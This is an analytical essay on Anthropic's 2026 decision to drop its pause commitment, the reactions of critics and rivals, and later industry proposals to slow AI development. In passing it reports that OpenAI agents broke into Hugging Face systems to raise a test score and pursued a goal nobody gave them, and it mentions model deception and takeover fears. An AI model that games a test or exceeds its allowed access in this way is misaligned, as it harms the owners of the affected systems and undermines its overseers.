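Anthropic argued that a company that paused alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. It acknowledged in the same document that this situation "has not yet arisen", but dropped the commitment because it expected pausing to conflict with staying competitive and wanted to prepare.

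Anthropic also thought a pause would be hard to justify to outsiders, since its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out how much its models could help with biological weapons, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such trials finish, more powerful models are available. The company considered defining its higher safety levels loosely enough to comply easily, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

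Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models. He did not think it made sense to make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". He said that if all of Anthropic's competitors were transparently doing the right thing about catastrophic risk, Anthropic would do at least as well. He denied that the new policy was a U-turn.

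Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, objected more generally to binding promises. According to Mowshowitz, he argued that companies know too little in advance to choose them well, and that Anthropic had chosen some badly. He also told critics that the situation might be different if there were broad political support for treating AI like nuclear power and slowing it down as much as safety required. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic also defended the rewrite by arguing that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

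In making these arguments, Anthropic conceded that leading by example has considerable limits. It had hoped its thresholds would persuade other developers to act, but now said it could not commit to the strongest safeguards unless others adopted them too. Some of its staff went further. Sam Bowman, a researcher, wrote that the company had misjudged how favourable the environment for policy and coordination would be by 2026. Drake Thomas said the first RSP was meant to help turn if-then commitments into regulation by showing that they worked. He thought it had failed at this, partly because of "somewhat limited substantive uptake at other companies".

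Thomas's remark is useful evidence because he had little reason to understate Anthropic's influence. It is also consistent with SaferAI's finding that rivals' policies had the same outline as Anthropic's but committed them to much less. In its official review, by contrast, Anthropic counted the adoption of similar frameworks among the policy's successes.

Amodei has since described a tension in the race-to-the-top strategy. He thinks it works best when the careful company is ahead, because that company can then do more to raise others' standards, but he also thinks that being ahead speeds up the field. A leader that keeps a promise to pause gives up the position from which it hopes to influence everyone else. This helps explain why Anthropic found its promise so hard to keep, though the same reasoning could justify dropping almost any expensive safeguard.

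### The critics, and GovAI's mixed verdict

Mowshowitz approved of Anthropic's honesty. He thought it better to break a promise openly and in advance than to change the policy quietly just before releasing a model. But he still considered the change a broken promise that people had relied on. He expected it to make future agreements harder, between companies and with governments. He also warned that by endorsing the logic of a race, Anthropic would weaken other companies' willingness to make sacrifices and encourage those that wanted to go ahead regardless.

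Anthropic could reply that it had always reserved the right to revise the RSP, and that since 2024 the policy had contained an exception for cases where competitors had weaker safeguards. Critics answer that its staff suggested otherwise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company. Some said the company was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from hackers working for states. Thomas agreed that much of the company's early language, and many of its employees' statements, had made the commitments sound more ironclad than they were. He said he was among those who had shown poor judgment.

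Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, suspected that the pause commitment had also affected regulation. He said Anthropic and its staff had used it to argue for voluntary if-then commitments when governments were more open to stricter rules. If so, the commitment reassured governments, and Anthropic dropped it once they had lost interest in regulating. Thomas disputed this and said the aim had been to make regulation more likely. Neither pointed to an official who had acted differently because of the RSP, so this version of the free-riding argument still lacks a documented case.

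Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, summed up Anthropic's position as promising in 2024 to keep its promises, then saying "Nvm" (never mind) in 2026. Chris Painter of METR was more sympathetic and liked the emphasis on public reporting, but he saw the rewrite as a sign that methods for assessing risk were not keeping up with the technology. He also worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm.

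Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the commitment and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the commitment but use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its own models added little risk. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why, and offer something in return. They preferred the third option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

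They still saw a loss, because a pause would have been a credible signal of serious danger and might have pushed governments to act. They did not expect the same reaction if Anthropic published a Risk Report in which it called the risk unacceptable and then defended releasing the model. They also thought Anthropic could have made some inexpensive promises that did not depend on anyone else, such as keeping a minimum number of staff on its safety goals or holding a board vote before releasing its most capable models. They wrote that if the problem was that no company could act alone, then by its own logic Anthropic had to push harder for regulation.

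The effect on rivals of dropping the commitment depends on how firm they thought it was. If managers at OpenAI or Google DeepMind read the policy as Williams and Freund did, they never expected Anthropic to pause, and the change would have mattered little to them. If they believed what Habryka says he was told, the rewrite removed a real example of restraint.

### Did rivals follow the leader down?

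Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, particularly on pausing, without becoming more transparent in return. A few months later, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had, like Anthropic, weakened or voided their pledges to pause. But the institute did not date these changes, and it stopped collecting evidence on June 3, just over three months after the rewrite. The dates of the companies' own revisions help show which changes came before the rewrite and which may have come after.

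| Company | Before February 24, 2026 | Afterwards, or at an unknown date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025: allowed itself to relax requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | May 2026: added a document on legal compliance and kept its main framework |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025: said that adopting its framework might depend on others; September 2025: replaced this with narrower comparisons and made several promises vaguer | April 2026: published version 3.1; the institute reports that the company has "effectively voided" earlier pause commitments, without dating this |
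| Meta | February 2025: tied its critical threshold to whether a catastrophe would be impossible without its particular model | Published a new framework, probably between late 2025 and June 2026; the institute reports backsliding on pausing, without dating it |
| xAI | August 2025: removed firm promises from its draft, then released a model that exceeded its numerical limit on lying | The institute does not list it among the companies that retreated on pausing |

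OpenAI had weakened its framework ten months before Anthropic's rewrite by adding a clause that lets it adjust requirements according to competitors' behaviour. The institute's reviewer objected to that clause. xAI had also loosened its promises before the rewrite and had little left to withdraw.

Google DeepMind is harder to judge. It began making its safeguards depend on other developers a year before Anthropic's rewrite, but it published another version of its own framework about seven weeks after the rewrite. Companies seldom revise such policies that quickly. Thomas said that Anthropic's staff could read early discussions of something like version 3.0 in January 2025, more than a year before it appeared. Google DeepMind had therefore probably drafted much of its April version before it saw Anthropic's.

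Meta is the most plausible case of a company lowering its standards because Anthropic did, since its new framework seems to have appeared around the time Anthropic rewrote its own. But the condition in Meta's first framework had already left it plenty of room to continue development. Showing that Anthropic influenced Meta would require a firm pause commitment in Meta's first framework, a weaker one in the second, and some sign that the drafters had Anthropic in mind.

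Williams and Freund named no company that had cited the rewrite, and neither did the institute in its findings on safety frameworks. This is only weak evidence against influence, since a company has little to gain by announcing that it is copying a competitor's retreat. A statement from a rival's employee that the rewrite had settled an internal argument would be much stronger evidence than either the dates or the lack of citations.

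The table mostly shows that competitors were already weakening their promises while Anthropic's pause commitment was still in force, so Anthropic's example was not enough to prevent this. Competitors may still have been imitating the exception that Anthropic had broadened in October 2024. They could also have influenced Anthropic, since Kaplan gave their behaviour as a reason for the rewrite. But according to Thomas, Anthropic was discussing a new kind of policy before Google DeepMind or OpenAI had published a competitor clause, so those clauses cannot have started the discussion. All of these companies faced similar commercial pressure, which may explain the pattern better than imitation in either direction.

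The rewrite is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, in which Anthropic and these four rivals promised governments that they would not go ahead with a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. This joint promise to pause did not stop the companies from retreating.

### "Across the board"

The harshest judgment of the rewrite's effects came from one reviewer for the institute's July 2026 Safety Index, who wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But the institute's summary attributes the phrase to "reviewers" and applies it to the retreat by all four companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* then reported it as the panel's view.

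The institute's evidence shows that four leading developers have weaker pause commitments than they once had. Its reviewers also saw the same flaw in all the developers' frameworks, which let a company relax its rules if its competitors are not strict about theirs. A reviewer could reasonably expect this to encourage a race to the bottom. But at least one of the four weakened its commitment well before Anthropic did, and the evidence does not show that Anthropic caused the others to weaken theirs.

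The frameworks did improve in some respects. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published more detailed ones as American and European legal deadlines approached, although a framework can gain detail even as its most important promise is weakened.

The reviewer's judgment is easier to defend as a claim about trust. After February, outsiders had more reason to doubt any company's promise to do something expensive later, because the company most associated with such promises had withdrawn its own. Some people who had defended Anthropic said they would no longer take its word, though those who had always distrusted it had little trust to lose. Nobody seems to have measured whether officials, customers or employees at other companies now trust frameworks less.

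### Whether the replacements spread

Anthropic could still raise standards while promising less itself if rivals copied the reporting that came with the rewrite, as Williams and Freund hoped they would. In March 2026 the two found that no other frontier developer explained its decisions to go ahead in a structured way. In July the institute credited Anthropic with outside reviews of its Risk Reports, but its summary of each company's progress mentioned no similar report or roadmap at any rival. No clear case of adoption has emerged since, although a few months is a short time for a new practice to spread.

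If rivals later adopt Anthropic's practices, the law will make it difficult to tell whether Anthropic influenced them. California requires developers to produce quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, and the European code calls for "Safety and Security Reports". Williams and Freund think both cover broadly the same information as Anthropic's Risk Reports. A rival that publishes something similar may therefore be reusing work it had to do anyway. A roadmap with dated goals would be better evidence of Anthropic's influence, especially if the rival also reported the goals it had missed.

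The reports give competitors a fairly demanding example to copy. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its case on misalignment as a series of claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It then lists ways the claims could be wrong and includes Claude's own review of the assessment.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) disagreed with part of the report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that in a system card dated the day before, Anthropic had said,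 with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet that threshold. A disagreement like this could have decided whether Anthropic had to pause under the old policy, but now it mainly affects what the company has to report and who reviews it, unless one of the policy's remaining conditions for a delay is met.

METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that, before publication, Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, but it means that competition, which had already led Anthropic to drop the pause commitment from its policy, also limits the openness that was supposed to compensate for that change.

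The Roadmap has produced some results. By April, Anthropic had launched its security research projects and finished an internal report on how keeping more user data could improve its safeguards. In October it reported completing another goal, an automated search for jailbreaks, almost three months before the target date, though it had only moderate confidence of success when it set that goal. But Anthropic chose the goals and judged the results itself, which makes it easier for a rival to publish a similar roadmap than to do comparable safety work.

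### A pause without a commitment

On November 30, 2026, nine months after giving up its promise to pause, Anthropic announced a limited pause. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that the company would hold back its next model while it strengthened safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Amodei said the delay could last longer if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

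The six-week delay counts against the fear that Anthropic would never again slow down for safety, and supports Karnofsky's view that a company can act cautiously without a rule requiring it to. But Anthropic only delayed a release. It kept developing models, and in the same month Amodei wrote that pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable. Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever made an important sacrifice by pausing for an extended period, but six weeks is probably too short to qualify.

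The delay may also have cost Anthropic little. The company's shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Investors may have welcomed the caution or been relieved that the delay was short. A rival could conclude that it can afford a brief delay, and a race to the top depends on that kind of proof. The rival would learn less about a long delay, and it could not predict when Anthropic would next hold back a model, because the policy no longer sets a general rule for that.

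## From example to joint promises in 2026

When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, it argued that one company could achieve little by stopping alone. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that all the leading developers slow down together. A rival should find this easier to accept than following one company's example, because it would lose customers by slowing down alone but can keep its market position if its competitors slow down too. Rivals did endorse the proposal within hours, although endorsing a slowdown is much easier than carrying one out.

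### Support for slowing down before September

Staff and managers at several companies had already backed a slower pace in July, when more than 1,100 people signed a public statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nearly half worked at Anthropic, but 330 came from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing progress that did not yet exist, so executives could sign without promising to slow down themselves.

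That summer, OpenAI's AI agents broke into real systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training its models. He later said the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt. OpenAI paused because of its own accident, so the pause is poor evidence that Anthropic's example had any effect.

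### The proposed standards body

The most detailed plan for joint action came from Google DeepMind. On July 14 its chief executive, Hassabis, proposed an American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body would be modelled on FINRA, the private, industry-funded organisation that regulates US brokers under government oversight. AI companies would provide most of its funding, and its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

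The body would first choose benchmarks. Any model that scored above certain thresholds on them would count as a frontier model. Its developer would be encouraged to publish technical details, vet key staff and spend enough on safety research. Developers would voluntarily submit such models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test them for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. It would also look for deception and attempts to get around safeguards.

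Once these tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. The body would design its first tests with the companies' help, but Hassabis wanted it to develop secret ones later so that developers could not train their models to pass them. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough.

Hassabis had discussed the idea with the White House, European officials and competing developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026). In *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he told Axios that the other leaders agreed at a high level and that he hoped the body would be running before the end of the year. Peers reported in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that Altman and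 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, were among those who praised the plan.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasted Hassabis's plan with Amodei's preference for something stronger, a federal agency that could block a model from its first day. But by September 15, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's proposal, so in this case Anthropic was following a competitor.

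### Nine hours on September 12

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors (recursive self-improvement), and the Hugging Face breach had shown how a group of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He worried that within 6–12 months a similar group might be able to take over the entire internet. He hoped that slowing down would give researchers an extra year or two to work on alignment before models reached critical levels of capability.

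Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this whatever its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law required it. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei did not want democracies to slow down by more than their lead over China, so his offer depended partly on developers who had not joined the discussion.

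Berkowitz (2026) gives the day's timeline in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Amodei published at 10 a.m. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company xAI had become SpaceXAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that developers needed to pace frontier development. At 7 p.m. Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

Altman made the most specific offer of the three. He called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He also welcomed federal safety standards but said OpenAI did not need to wait for a new law to act. Musk and Hassabis endorsed the general direction but offered no comparable new measure that day.

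All three men named Amodei or his essay, so it clearly prompted their statements, but it is less clear that it changed their minds. The day before, Altman had said in an interview that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Two months earlier, Hassabis had suggested that his standards body might coordinate a slowdown. Musk is more likely to have been persuaded, since he had stayed out of earlier calls to slow down.

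The earlier talks help explain the speed of the replies. The executives had spent weeks discussing common standards, so they did not have to work out their position in an afternoon. They may also have known that the essay was coming, but showing this would require evidence such as a shared draft or a message between the companies.

The pressure had also grown that week when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". His departure may have hurried both Amodei and his competitors. But Amodei gave different reasons, and OpenAI's breach had already given every developer grounds for concern.

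The companies had a political reason to speak publicly. The midterm elections were 51 days away, some members of Congress wanted the House to stay in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to force a pause. Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others. President Trump did not add to the pressure and dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes".

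The breach and the earlier talks probably explain why the companies broadly agreed, while the resignation and the elections help explain why they said so in September. Amodei's influence is easiest to see in the embedded evaluators. Anthropic promised them unconditionally, and Altman promised to match that measure, which would let outsiders see more of his company's work.

### Why competition law matters

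A company can invite evaluators in without making any agreement with its competitors, but agreeing with them to slow down is legally riskier. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, but they rule some kinds illegal whatever the justification. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, warned that courts might treat a pause this way, because competitors would be agreeing on when to bring products to market.

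The details that make a pause trustworthy also increase the antitrust risk. Anthropic has said that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. But if competitors settle those terms among themselves, their deal looks more like an agreement to restrict output. A vague promise is legally safer, but it gives each company less reason to believe the others will keep it.

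A company can still slow down on its own, and a rival that independently does the same has not necessarily made an agreement. Congress could also require a slowdown or exempt a supervised one from antitrust law. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Altman was right that OpenAI could improve its safety without an antitrust exemption, but it might still need one to agree with Anthropic to delay a model.

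So one company's example can still matter even when companies want to act together. A leader can show that outside evaluators are practical, and each rival can then use them on its own. To limit the whole industry's pace, the leader mainly needs to persuade governments.

### Would the rules protect the leaders?

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who was writing them and whose interests they would protect. Smaller developers already had cause to worry about being left out. In August, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that these developers were unhappy with a government framework discussed at a White House meeting with the leading companies.

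Rules can favour established companies even if the people who write them care about safety. A large developer can more easily pay for tests or survive a 30-day delay. It may also help choose the benchmarks, and a slowdown could preserve its lead. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. He granted that the concern might be genuine but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself.

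Hassabis's plan answers part of this objection. It exempts models below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities, and applies the same thresholds to any developer that reaches them. A limit that binds only the most capable models might even help smaller companies catch up. But the exemption ends when a smaller company becomes a serious competitor, which is when rules written by its rivals could hurt it most. Independent board members and public thresholds would help only if the large companies that pay for the body could not control its decisions.

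David Sacks, a former Trump official who still advises the president on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they did not, their proposal was a bid for "regulatory capture" or an election stunt. A voluntary delay would show that the two companies were willing to bear some of the burden themselves, though not that the proposed rules were fair to smaller companies.

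### Promises and actions by December

Between September and early December, the companies announced more promises than actions.

| Measure | Developer | Last reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic | Started by October 15 |
| Embedded evaluators | OpenAI | Promised in September |
| Standards body | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | In preparation in mid-September |
| Internal checks, outside audits and board oversight | Six companies | Promised on September 29, with some parts already in place |
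| Wait before using a new model to improve later ones | Anthropic | Adopted as an experiment on November 30 |
| Delay to the next model | Anthropic | Announced on November 30, to last at least six weeks |
| Limit on the whole industry's pace | All frontier developers | Proposed |

The September 29 promise was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it calls for internal controls on models, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord created no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

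The accord included Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders had not been among those endorsing Amodei's essay on September 12. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the warnings about AI "irresponsible" two weeks before he signed, so signing evidently did not require him to support a slowdown. Deutscher (2026) also noted in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the companies had already adopted several of the practices. The board committee may be a real addition for Anthropic, the supposed leader, which lagged behind OpenAI here and has now joined others in a promise that requires it to catch up.

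Commercial competition continued on the day of the signing, when OpenAI launched a personal assistant and other products designed to work more independently (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Altman had postponed OpenAI's initial public offering, but the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Anthropic went ahead with its own offering and released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. None of this broke a promise, because Amodei had said that pacing did not mean halting technical progress.

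Anthropic acted fastest on evaluators. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access, and that the company was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic said evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. Three weeks later, METR published an assessment based on extensive private information. Anthropic could remove confidential material from it, but METR could disclose any removal and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Rivals could usefully copy this arrangement because it protects trade secrets without letting a company hide that it removed something. If OpenAI gave a team similar access and rights, it would match Anthropic in substance.

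On November 30 Anthropic took a small step towards slowing down. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and that the wait might grow over time. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that Amodei proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, and that the six-week delay applied to pretraining, the first main stage of building a model. If so, Anthropic delayed some development as well as a release.

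In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) thought 14 days was far too short. He assumed, optimistically, that there would be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and the level of capability he feared. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 12 weeks, well short of the year or two Amodei had hoped to gain. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add at most 12–18 months. The real delay would probably be shorter in either case, because researchers could keep using older models while they waited.

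These steps are less firm than Anthropic's old pause commitment. Amodei described them as first steps that the company hopes to formalise over time. By mid-November it had apparently not added even the September promise of embedded evaluators to its Responsible Scaling Policy. If a rival's framework required a similar wait, that would be stronger evidence of influence than another statement of support.

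The companies' positions on federal law also moved towards more oversight in 2026. In June OpenAI proposed that Congress write recent and pending state laws into federal law, an approach that Khan (2026) described as "reverse federalism" in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. That same week, two members of Congress released a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act. Anthropic's June framework would have required developers to publish regular risk reports and hire independent evaluators. It would have overridden state laws only on the safety functions that the federal law covered. By November Amodei also wanted a law that gave evaluators employee-like access and limited self-improvement and the pace of frontier AI development.

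Sanders's push to ban the most advanced AI went much further than anything these companies had proposed. A company's own blueprint is a fairly weak test of its commitment, since the company can leave out any duty it would not accept. Support for a bill that lets regulators delay its next model would be a stronger test.
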